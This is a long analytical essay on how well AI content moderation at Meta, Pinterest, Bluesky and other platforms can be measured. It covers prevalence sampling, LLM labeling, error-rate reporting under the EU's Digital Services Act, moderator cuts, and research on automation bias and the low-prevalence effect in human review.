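The labels also have to be more accurate than the system they test. If reviewers wrongly mark one good decision in 1,000 as a failure, a sample of 30,000 will contain about 30 false alarms that experts will have to recheck. Missed failures are harder to notice. If reviewers recognize only half of the real failures, finding none in 30,000 checks rules out only failure rates above two in 10,000. At the pace Liu and colleagues describe for expert labels at Meta, a few hundred a week, 30,000 labels would take about two years. The result would apply only to the kind of decision sampled, so a test on English posts would not show how accurate the system is on Amharic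 ones.

Measuring prevalence takes a lot of work for the same reason. When reviewers find too few violations in a sample of views, Meta publishes only an upper limit. It gives the example of terrorist propaganda, for which the limit is four views in 10,000. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but not private conversations.

A platform can get more from the same number of labels by sampling risky content more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose 1% of views go to posts that a classifier considers risky. Reviewers check 5,000 of those views and find 500 violations, then check 5,000 of the other views and find five. The estimate is

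(1% × 10%) + (99% × 0.1%) ≈ 0.2%

A plain random sample of 10,000 views would have contained about 20 violations instead of 505, and the estimate would have been much less certain. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a more elaborate version used at Pinterest, which increased the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. Their method gives even the safest-looking post some chance of selection, because otherwise the sample could never include the violations that the classifier overlooks.

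### Using an LLM to do the measuring

At Pinterest, an LLM also labels the sample. The company says this costs less than a tenth as much as human review, so it can measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly, as it did before. Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement, not to remove posts. The LLM is separate from the models that enforce the rules, so the two are less likely to share a blind spot.

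The main danger comes from innocent posts. If the LLM labels all the sampled content, the result is

measured prevalence = (recall × true prevalence) + (wrong-flag rate × (1 − true prevalence))

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the LLM recognizes 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. If a model update then raises the wrong-flag rate to 0.15%, the measured prevalence rises to 0.24%, and violations appear to have become more common although nothing has changed for users.

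If the team knows the LLM's error rates, it can work backwards:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − wrong-flag rate) ÷ (recall − wrong-flag rate)

In the first case this gives (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. But the correction works only while the error rates are up to date. Those rates can drift, as engineers call it, when content or policies change or companies update their models, so a labeler that was accurate in January may not be accurate in June.

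Dobi and colleagues describe several checks on the LLM they use to measure prevalence. Before they rely on it for a policy, they compare its labels with the majority vote of three people. Afterwards, people label a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the LLM on new gold sets. If the measured prevalence jumps, the system labels the same posts again, and experts examine the posts that influenced the result most before anyone treats the increase as real. On Pinterest's gold sets, the LLM's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'. The company has described its method but keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check the results.

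### What Meta publishes about its mistakes

Meta first published its precision for all removals, meaning the share that were correct, in late 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of 2026, put it at around 91% for Facebook and around 92% for Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake.

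Meta also reports the same mistakes as a share of everything people post, which makes them look much smaller. In the third quarter of 2025, it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. But people had posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The share of all content is useful for judging how much moderation disturbs the platform as a whole, but the one-in-eleven figure is more relevant to someone whose post has just been removed.

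Spam can dominate a platform's overall precision figure. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million pieces of spam with 93% precision and eight million violent posts with only 60% precision, its combined precision would still be 92%. Meta accounts for this when it counts its wrongful removals. It measures precision separately for different kinds of violation, multiplies the share of wrong removals in each kind (100% minus its precision) by the number of removals, and adds up the results. But the headline figures in its reports are still one number per platform.

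An average over several months can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025, but it did not say how long the period was. If wrongful removals double for three days, the quarter's total rises by only about 3%. A daily check of 200 random removals would show the problem at once, because reviewers would find about 40 mistakes instead of the usual 20.

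Precision doesn't account for violations that nobody removed. The best evidence on those is prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, which Meta credits to using LLMs to close gaps in enforcement. Over the same period, the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events.

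The fall in nudity is probably real, since it is large and Meta had changed how it enforced the rule. But Meta may have changed how it measured prevalence at the same time, since it said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence. If the LLM that labels the samples makes the same mistakes as the LLM that removes posts, both will miss the same pictures, and prevalence will seem to fall further than it did. Meta could check for this by having people label some of the same samples and publishing both results.

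Some kinds of harm have no prevalence figures. Meta (2026) told a British parliamentary committee in a May update that it could not give prevalence figures for misinformation the way it does for bullying.

### "13 percent fewer mistakes"

Meta's most direct comparison of AI with people is a single sentence. According to Dupré, Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest tests, the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. The Decoder had reported the same two figures months earlier, from tests that began in March.

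A relative figure is hard to interpret without the underlying error rate. Making 13% fewer mistakes than people means an error rate of 8.7% if people are wrong 10% of the time, and about 1.7% if they are wrong 2% of the time. Meta has not given the error rate for either the people or the automated system. It also has not said how many posts it tested, in which languages and under which policies, whether the people were its experts or ordinary contract reviewers, or who decided which answers were right. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or also includes harmful posts that stayed up.

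The size of the test matters because 13% is a small difference. If people are wrong 5% of the time and the two sides judge separate random samples, each side needs about 16,500 posts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Meta certainly has that many posts, but it is harder to guess whether it had enough good labels.

Average accuracy can improve while some users get worse treatment. For example, if human reviewers make mistakes on 5% of all posts, an AI system could bring that rate down by making fewer mistakes on most posts, yet make more mistakes on the remaining tenth, which might be in languages it handles badly.

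| | Posts | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most content | 90,000 | 4,500 (5%) | 3,600 (4%) |
| The rest | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 750 (7.5%) |
| All content | 100,000 | 5,000 (5%) | 4,350 (4.35%) |

Total mistakes could fall by 13%, as they did in Meta's tests, while mistakes affecting people in the smaller group rise by 50%. Meta's published results don't show whether this happened, but results broken down by language and policy would.

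In March 2026, Meta reported results for particular kinds of violation, each using a different measure. One system found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no existing team had caught. This is good evidence that the system finds new scams, but it doesn't show how many scams there were in total or how many innocent messages the system also blocked.

Another system caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This is the strongest of the three results because it covers both kinds of error, and flagging more posts would normally make one of them worse. But Meta gave no sample size or starting rate, and the system may have caught more partly because it reviewed more posts.

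The third result was that user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%. This could easily mean there were fewer impostors, since a system that compares profile details and posting patterns should be good at finding them, but reports also fall when users stop bothering to make them. A count of impostor accounts in a random sample would be better evidence.

### Independent tests of models and people

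Very few outside studies compare models with professional moderators on the same material. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with a team of reviewers at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. Both judged 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98, and the two best models scored 0.91. Human review cost $974, while one of those two models cost $28.

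The gap in F1 understates how much worse the models did than the reviewers. The best models found about as many violations as the reviewers but raised many more false alarms. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. That difference would matter a great deal on a platform where most videos are harmless.

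The test favored the reviewers, however, because the correct answers came from their own labels, after a senior colleague had checked a sample of them. If the colleague could see the reviewer's answer, he or she may have been inclined to accept it. In one case the reviewer was wrong and all six models were right, because they recognized the fictional serial killer Dexter. The models also date from early 2025, so although the study is good evidence that well-trained people did better than those models, it is weak evidence about the ones platforms use today.

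Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on the Bluesky posts, with Bluesky's policy in the prompt, and compared the models with Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and people. One set of 1,000 posts was a random sample, and another was 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labeled as violations. The table gives each result as precision / recall.

| System | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had labeled |
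|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% / 67% | 88% / 97% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% / 58% | 87% / 98% |
| Gemma 4 (open-weight) | 42% / 67% | 87% / 97% |
| Bluesky's own system | 100% / 12% | 83% / 100% |

The models' precision is much lower in the first column, where under 3% of the posts were violations, than in the second, where 84% were. Bluesky's 100% recall in the second column doesn't show how many violations it misses, because that set contains only posts it had caught.

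The random sample contained 27 violations. Gemini found about 18 of them, which is consistent with a true recall from 48% to 81%. Bluesky's system found about three, consistent with 4% to 28%. The ranges are wide but do not overlap, so the models did catch more. They also flagged posts that broke no rules and that Bluesky left alone, about 15 in Gemini's case. If Gemini's flags led to automatic removal, nearly half of the removals would be wrong.

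In a third set, of 1,000 posts by verified organizations such as news outlets and universities, no model flagged anything. By the 3/n rule, the upper limit on the false alarm rate for such posts is about 0.3%. On the random posts, Gemini wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the innocent ones. Ordinary users' posts are evidently harder to judge, so a model's false alarm rate on posts by verified organizations is a poor guide to its rate on theirs.

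The most recent benchmark, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, October 2026), tested Jev and Laya, two models that read rules and posts like an LLM but return only a choice or a score. On Reddit comments, a system had to name the rule that each comment broke, or say that it broke none. Half of the comments broke no rule, so a system that always answered "none" would score 50%. Jev's best score was 58.3%, and the best published result for GPT-5.2, a general LLM, was 57.7%. The benchmark included no human moderators for comparison.

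Both scores are poor, and Jev's is worse than it looks, because it named the right rule for only 26.5% of the comments that broke one. The task is harder than most moderation, since each Reddit community has its own rules and many of them have little to do with harm. In six large communities, Jev scored 52.7% when given all the rules and 65.1% when also given five past decisions on similar cases from the same community.

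The two also tested whether a platform could trust Jev's decisions when it was confident. On a text version of the Bluesky posts, Jev was at least 80% confident about 72% of its decisions, and 94.3% of those were right. On the Reddit test, it was that confident about 41% of its decisions, and only 67.6% of those were right. A platform that chose its confidence threshold on one kind of content and applied it to another could therefore get an error rate five or six times what it expected.

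*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of 2,166 combinations of pictures and text, helps explain such results. Models could partly identify the evidence that mattered under a policy, but they often failed to work out how several rules fitted together, judge whether there was enough evidence, or change a decision when given new information. In the teacher's case, a model with this weakness might detect both the slur and the caption but still miss that the caption excuses the slur.

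These studies support the view that LLMs find many violations that older systems miss. They do not settle whether current models make fewer mistakes than professional reviewers, because the only study that included such reviewers used old models. Meta's tests are probably the best evidence on that question, but unfortunately the company has published little about them.

### Results by language

Average accuracy scores are most likely to obscure differences in performance between languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems, from a simple word list to two recent multilingual safety models, in 11 languages. The test included contrasting sentences, such as one that used "queer" as an insult and another that used it when discussing the fight for rights. A system that reacts only to the word cannot tell these sentences apart.

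Sabadin and colleagues scored each system by the chance that it rates a harmful sentence above a harmless one, where 50% is no better than guessing. They compared this score with the accuracy of an individual native speaker on the same sentences, and 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language scored lower. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew as systems improved.

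Meta's published figures could miss such a gap. A system that understood too little Arabic to flag more than a few posts would make hardly any wrongful removals. It would therefore seem to treat Arabic speakers more fairly than anyone else, even while threats against them stayed up. Judging moderation in a language requires figures for both wrongful removals and missed violations in that language. Meta samples removals in multiple languages, but it does so to produce one global precision figure.

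Sabadin and colleagues deliberately chose hard sentences, so their results are not error rates for everyday posts. The five systems tested did not include Meta's own, and two of the three researchers work at the company Tuteliq. But Levi and colleagues also found that models did worse on content in languages other than English. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as being about drugs, alcohol or tobacco.

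### What employees and outside monitors report

Meta's employees describe the same weakness. According to Dupré, those who spoke to the Guardian in November 2026 said that the AI systems take down posts that should stay up, in addition to their complaints about nuance and languages other than English. One said that human reviewers were essential for nuanced decisions and that without them there would of course be mistakes. In the earlier Financial Times report, according to The Decoder, an insider said the models were still removing harmless posts or quietly hiding them from other users.

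The employees see individual failures that a global average doesn't show, and they know what the rules are supposed to mean. But they see mostly the cases that went wrong, because people don't ask for help with correct decisions. They may also fear for their jobs, since their teams have shrunk. Their accounts are good evidence that certain kinds of error happen, but poor evidence of how often they happen. The accounts don't contradict Meta's figures, because a system can make 13% fewer mistakes overall and still do badly on the posts the employees describe.

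The Guardian also reported that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, a monthly rate more than six times as high. Monitors saw restrictions surge around political events in places including Brazil, Turkey and the United States. Meta said that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation or advocacy were baseless.

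The increase could mean that Meta's systems are making many more mistakes, that more people have heard of Repro Uncensored, that the group has looked harder, or that Meta disabled more accounts for good reasons. The group's count of 657 takedowns can't be used to calculate an error rate, because some of the takedowns may have been correct and nobody outside Meta knows how many accounts it took down in total. The count could also be too low, since most people who lose an account have never heard of Repro Uncensored.

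The 657 cases are still worth investigating. If independent reviewers examined all of them and found that most of the takedowns were wrong, that would reveal a serious failure that Meta's samples may have missed, though it would not give Meta's overall error rate. Accounts that discuss sensitive political subjects are a tiny part of all accounts, so a random sample of removals will contain very few of them. If the wrongful takedowns had something in common, such as a language or a phrase, auditors could draw a larger sample of accounts that share it.

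### Error rates and audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how they use automated moderation and to give indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires very large platforms to publish these reports every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by each official EU language. Meta changed the timing of its own integrity reports in 2026 to match this schedule.

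Meta's 13% is not broken down by language. Such a breakdown would not help speakers of Arabic or Hindi, though, because neither is an official language of the EU. The two articles also don't specify how to calculate an error rate, and different methods can give very different results. Suppose a system removes 100,000 posts and 8,000 of the removals are wrong. If the platform checks a random sample of the removals, it will report an error rate of about 8%. If it counts only the decisions that it reversed after users complained, and 400 complaints succeeded, it will report 0.4%. Neither figure includes violations that the system left up. A reader who compares two platforms' error rates therefore has to find out first what each platform counted.

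Article 37 also requires a very large platform to pay for an independent audit, at least once a year, of whether it has met its obligations under the Act, including those on risk assessment, complaints and transparency. The platform must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or has comments, they must recommend specific changes, and the platform then has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it will not. It must also publish the audit.

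The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors. To limit the conflict of interest this creates, the Act bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result and from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

An audit of this kind tests compliance with the law, and the Act sets no maximum error rate. An auditor can check whether Meta published an accuracy figure for Polish, whether the figure follows from the company's data, and whether Meta took reasonable steps against the risks it had identified. In principle, a platform could report a high error rate honestly and still satisfy the transparency rules. To check whether the reported rate is right, the auditor would have to draw a new sample of decisions in each language, including posts the system left up, and have its own reviewers label them before seeing what the platform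 decided.

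## The work that stays with staff, and how well people catch AI errors

Most of the people who check a platform's AI are employed by the platform or its contractors, though an outside auditor can hire its own reviewers. In March 2026, Meta said that people would still write its moderation policies, train the models, test them before launch and monitor them afterwards. People would also handle the most difficult and high-stakes cases, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and inform the police when the law requires it.

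### Deciding cases and supervising systems

Meta has published this list of jobs but not the powers that go with each one. The table shows what such jobs normally involve.

| Job | What the person sees | What they decide | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing policy | Hard cases, complaints, enforcement figures | What the rules allow | A bad rule, for every post it covers |
| Labeling and training | A sampled post and the policy | The right label for that post | Nothing directly, though the label affects later decisions |
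| Approving a model | Test results beside those of experienced reviewers | Whether the model is accurate enough | The model's launch |
| Monitoring a model | Accuracy figures and sudden changes in them | Whether to adjust the model | A faulty model, after it has made some mistakes |
| Novel or high-impact cases | The post or account, with its context | Whether it breaks the rules | One wrong action |
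| Final appeals on disabled accounts | The account's history and the user's objection | Whether to restore the account | One wrong ban, after it has taken effect |
| Referrals to police | Signs of a threat or a crime | Whether the law requires a report | One mistaken report |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual names for three human oversight roles. A person in the loop approves each decision. A person on the loop watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person over the loop sets the system's goals and reviews its overall results.

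A person's role determines which mistakes they can catch. Suppose an AI model disables the accounts of 500 teachers who posted photographs of racist graffiti to protest it. One of them appeals, and a reviewer reads her caption and restores her account. The other 499 accounts stay disabled because the reviewer can decide only her case. An engineer who monitors the model could correct it for all 500 teachers, but mostly sees totals. On a platform that disables a million accounts a month, these mistakes would add only 0.05 percentage points to the error rate. The engineer will probably learn about the teachers only if the reviewer reports the mistake.

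Meta is moving people from deciding cases to supervising systems. It says people remain central to moderation, but that could be true of either kind of work, no matter how few posts they read.

Platforms divide the work between people and automated systems very differently. *HateBuffer* (2025) cites X's 2024 transparency report, according to which automated systems handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech without human involvement. TikTok's automated systems now make about 97% of its video removals. The two figures cover different content and measure different things, but they are so far apart that human review must play a much larger part at X, at least for hate speech.

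### Fewer people to do it

Meta plans to rely less on outside vendors, including Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Decoder reported that by June the shift to AI was already leading to layoffs, mainly among contractors, and that the Financial Times expected it to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed the point about cost and said the new systems did better work.

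Meta was also cutting its own staff. In August 2026, Katie Paul of Reuters described a plan called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, which Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up in January. Under the plan, AI would take over much of employees' daily work, and smaller teams would oversee it. Executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60%, in two waves. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on May 20. The night before, it had called off the second wave, which was planned for November.

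Meta told Reuters that the most drastic scenarios applied only to some teams and included moving people to other jobs. It moved thousands of employees to new teams and named producing training data for AI models as one of its new priorities. Meta would not say which units the scenarios covered, so outsiders cannot tell how many moderation jobs were lost in May. Paul also found internal data suggesting that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta hoped for. But those agents did general office work, so their problems are poor evidence about models that judge posts.

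The only figures for moderation teams come from employees who told the Guardian that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Dupré's account is milder, saying that some teams still have two-thirds or half of their former staff. A team of 30 would have 10 people left if it lost two-thirds of its staff and 20 if it kept two-thirds. One employee tried several times to raise a problem with a particular team, then found that the team no longer existed.

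Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report, adds that the cuts affected full-time staff who handled complex cases as well as low-paid contractors. If that is right, Meta has been cutting staff who do the work it promised to leave to people. It had already cut more than 100 risk-review jobs in October 2025.

TikTok has made similar cuts. In July 2025, staff in Berlin went on strike over a plan to close their trust and safety team of about 150 people and give the work to AI and contractors. A month later, TikTok told several hundred trust and safety staff in London that their jobs were at risk. The company said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using better technology. Unions replied that the cuts would make the platform less safe.

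The EU's Digital Services Act makes such changes easier to follow. Article 42 requires very large platforms to report how many people moderate content for their European service in each official EU language. In November 2023, after the first reports, the European Commission gave totals of 16,974 moderators for YouTube, 6,125 for TikTok and 2,294 for X. These numbers are old, and they are hard to compare because the platforms carry different amounts of content and one person may cover several languages. The reports are more useful for following one platform over time or finding languages with hardly any moderators.

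Judging whether a platform has enough moderators requires an estimate of how many it needs. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) made one for Twitter (now X) in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and about 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The team then simulated a system in which a model ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they get in their first ten minutes, and moderators review the highest-ranked tweets first.

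With Twitter's reported number of moderators, this system would have prevented an average of only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate speech across six languages. Readers of English, French and German would have had some real protection, but readers of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese would have had almost none. Preventing most exposure would have taken about 1,000 moderators for German and at least ten times as many for Arabic.

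Replacing the moderators with AI would not have solved the problem, because no model in the study, including GPT-5.1, could find most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many innocent ones. But the best models ranked tweets well enough to put about half of the hateful ones in the top 3.2%. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that enough moderators to prevent 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They concluded that the technology was good enough and that the hate stayed up because of how the company spent its money.

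That conclusion is persuasive for Twitter in 2022, but a platform with better models today might need fewer people. The estimate also depends on how well moderators recognize hate speech. By the study's averages, only about one in 22 tweets in that top 3.2% was hateful, and people are not good at finding rare things.

### What moderators no longer have to see

The cuts also spare people some terrible work. Former moderators in Kenya, employed by outside firms, have sued Meta. According to Știrile ProTV, they described post-traumatic stress disorder and other serious mental health problems after reviewing extremely violent and explicit images for $1.50 an hour. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks that suit AI better than people. If a model recognizes a repeat upload of a video of a killing, nobody has to watch it again. That is a benefit even if the model is no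 more accurate than a person, although moderators who lose their jobs also lose their income.

The staff who remain may benefit less. People still have to label graphic examples to train and test the models, and the cases that Meta keeps for people, such as threats to report to the police, can be among the most upsetting. Moderators may also get less rest between disturbing posts when their queues no longer contain routine spam.

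*HateBuffer* offers another way to protect moderators, by softening hateful text before they read it. A moderator still makes the decision, but might miss an important detail, such as which slur the author used.

### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer

A moderator often receives a case with the AI's label already attached. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when you should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by removing the teacher's photograph because the AI called it hate speech. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a coded threat.

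Either kind can cancel the value of a review. The escalation rule assumed that reviewers make up their own minds. Take its example again, where the AI was wrong about 20% of doubtful cases and a reviewer about 3%, with reviews at $0.50 and errors at $10. Now suppose that in a share *a* of such cases, the reviewer simply accepts the AI's answer:

error rate = a × 20% + (1 − a) × 3%

If the reviewer accepts half of the answers unchecked, the error rate rises from 3% to 11.5% and the average cost from $0.80 to $1.65, although the platform could still truthfully say that a person approved every decision. If the reviewer accepts more than about 71% unchecked, the review costs more than it saves.

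The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favorable view of AI. A moderation tool would create the same problem if reviewers could accept the AI's label with one click but had to write a paragraph to reject it.

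In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much an LLM's suggestions change people's labels. They paid 410 online workers to identify the themes in excerpts from community discussions, such as distrust of vaccines. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, and others saw no suggestions. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's themes when workers hadn't seen its suggestions, and 81–87% when they had.

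GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 79 seconds with it, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. Workers who had help also reported more confidence in their answers. When the screen showed the suggested themes already highlighted, all five workers agreed on 38% of them, up from 8% without help. That agreement came largely from five people reading the same suggestion, so a manager could mistake it for a sign of reliable work.

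The experiment does not show that the workers became less accurate. Themes in a conversation have no single correct answer, and GPT-4 may sometimes have identified one that people missed. Finding themes is also a vaguer task than applying a detailed moderation policy. But Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers, while the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. A platform that tests its AI against reviewers who can see the AI's labels will therefore get an inflated score.

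A correct label from an AI does not necessarily help either. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large and varied set of raters. Participants always saw the judgment of one demographic group among those raters, which sometimes differed from the majority. For some conversations, they also saw an AI model's prediction or short descriptions of features that the group tended to overlook.

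| Help given, besides the group's judgment | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| The AI's prediction | 48.2% |
| Features the group had overlooked | 60.9% |

In theory, the AI's prediction contained the most useful information, but people did no better with it. They probably could not tell whether to trust it over the group's judgment, whereas a description of something in the conversation gave them a reason they could check. An accuracy of 61% is still poor, and the participants were not trained moderators, but the study suggests that reviewers gain more from being shown evidence they overlooked than from a second verdict.

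These experiments may exaggerate the problem, because online workers have little reason to care about the answer. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, as they did in all four studies that found none.

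Professional moderators fall in between. They know the rules and do the job every day, but many work through long queues of similar cases, and some work for contractors that a platform may soon drop. The evidence on experts is a good reason to keep experienced staff for doubtful cases, but a weaker reason to trust a rushed contractor who approves the AI's labels all day.

### When violations are rare

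Experience helps much less with the low-prevalence effect, in which people searching for something rare often miss it when it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the experiment that first measured it. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they answered "yes". This shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but small studies tended to report bigger effects, which may mean that some weaker results were never published. People's ability to tell a target from anything else did not measurably decline. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no significant advantage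 over novices.

Moderators may also miss errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter sessions and more varied work might help moderators catch more errors.

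The obvious remedy is to have several people check each case, but this works only if each of them usually gets it right. If each person independently catches a violation with probability p, a majority of three catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent reviewers each catch 70% of violations, their majority vote catches 78%, but if each catches 49%, it catches only 48.5%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, had students look for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Tonneau and colleagues recommend several independent reviews to reduce moderators' errors. For rare violations, a platform that follows this advice would do better to look again at any post that even one reviewer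 flags than to rely on a majority vote.

The low-prevalence effect probably matters most when people audit decisions the AI made with high confidence. Posts that the AI classifies with low confidence contain plenty of violations, so moderators who review them will not get used to answering "no". Errors are much rarer in a sample of high-confidence decisions. If 2% of these decisions are wrong and reviewers check 470, the sample will contain about nine errors. Reviewers who miss 30% of those will find six or seven and estimate the error rate at about 1.4%. Like automation bias, the effect makes the AI seem more accurate than it is.

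The comparison with moderation has limits. Most of these experiments involve finding a shape in a picture, while moderators often have to judge what a sentence means. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each answer whether they were right, because the feedback repeatedly showed them how rare the targets were. Moderators seldom get feedback that quickly. In some classification tasks without feedback, people made the opposite mistake. As real examples became rarer, they began to count milder cases as well. A moderator who rarely sees a real threat might start to remove rude jokes.

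Few remedies have worked well. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt with seven, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in a simulation of breast screening, inserting test cases did not find more cancers than having a second person screen the images.

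Epping and colleagues had more success with 290 people on a website where users compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. In all the contests, about 20% of the cells that needed labels were cancerous. The website mixed in images whose answers it already knew, and told people after each of these whether they had been right. In some contests 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, and in others 50% did. The 50% mix made people miss fewer of the cancerous cells that needed labels, but also raise more false alarms.

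Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped as well. Even after a first correction to each person's answers, the averages were too low. Where nine people put the chance of cancer at between 29% and 43%, about three in four of the cells were really cancerous. The team used the known images to estimate how far off the averages were and corrected them with a simple formula:

corrected log-odds = α × original log-odds + β

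Here α stretches or shrinks the differences between answers, and β moves all the answers up or down. When only 20% of the known images showed cancer, groups that answered yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed about 9% after both corrections, with about 3% false alarms.

A platform could easily copy both ideas, because it has plenty of old cases with settled answers. It could add known violations to a moderator's queue and ask how sure the moderator is about each post. But adding threats and graphic images would expose moderators to more of the material that automation is supposed to spare them. Cases from milder categories might be enough for everyday practice.

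### Green's case against relying on human oversight

If people are this bad at catching a machine's mistakes, requiring a person to check every decision may do little good or even cause harm. The public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly correct it. When the algorithm fails, the blame can fall on the front-line worker who approved the result rather than on the officials who chose the algorithm.

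*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment that supports the first part of this argument. Participants who made decisions using a risk score were no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity in their decisions widened because they followed the score too closely.

Green wanted an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review both the justification and the evidence before the agency could go ahead. He did not conclude that agencies should remove people from oversight.

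Meta's promise that people make the final decision on disabled accounts reassures users much as outside approval of its moderation models would, though platforms are private companies and nobody has to approve their models. Many users will assume that the person has time to read the case and often disagrees with the AI. Meta could support that impression by publishing how often its staff overturn the AI's decisions. But that figure would be ambiguous, since a rate of zero could mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers aren't checking. To find out which, Meta would have to add some wrong AI decisions to the reviewers' queue without telling them and count how many they catch.

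One objection to Green is that he is too pessimistic about people, because experts doing familiar work show less automation bias. This is fair for specialists with time to think, but professionals do about as badly as everyone else at catching rare violations.

Lawmakers can also require effective oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act says that people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The Act does not list content moderation among its high-risk uses, but a platform could adopt the same standard. Green would probably answer that knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, so the platform should still have to test whether its reviewers catch errors.

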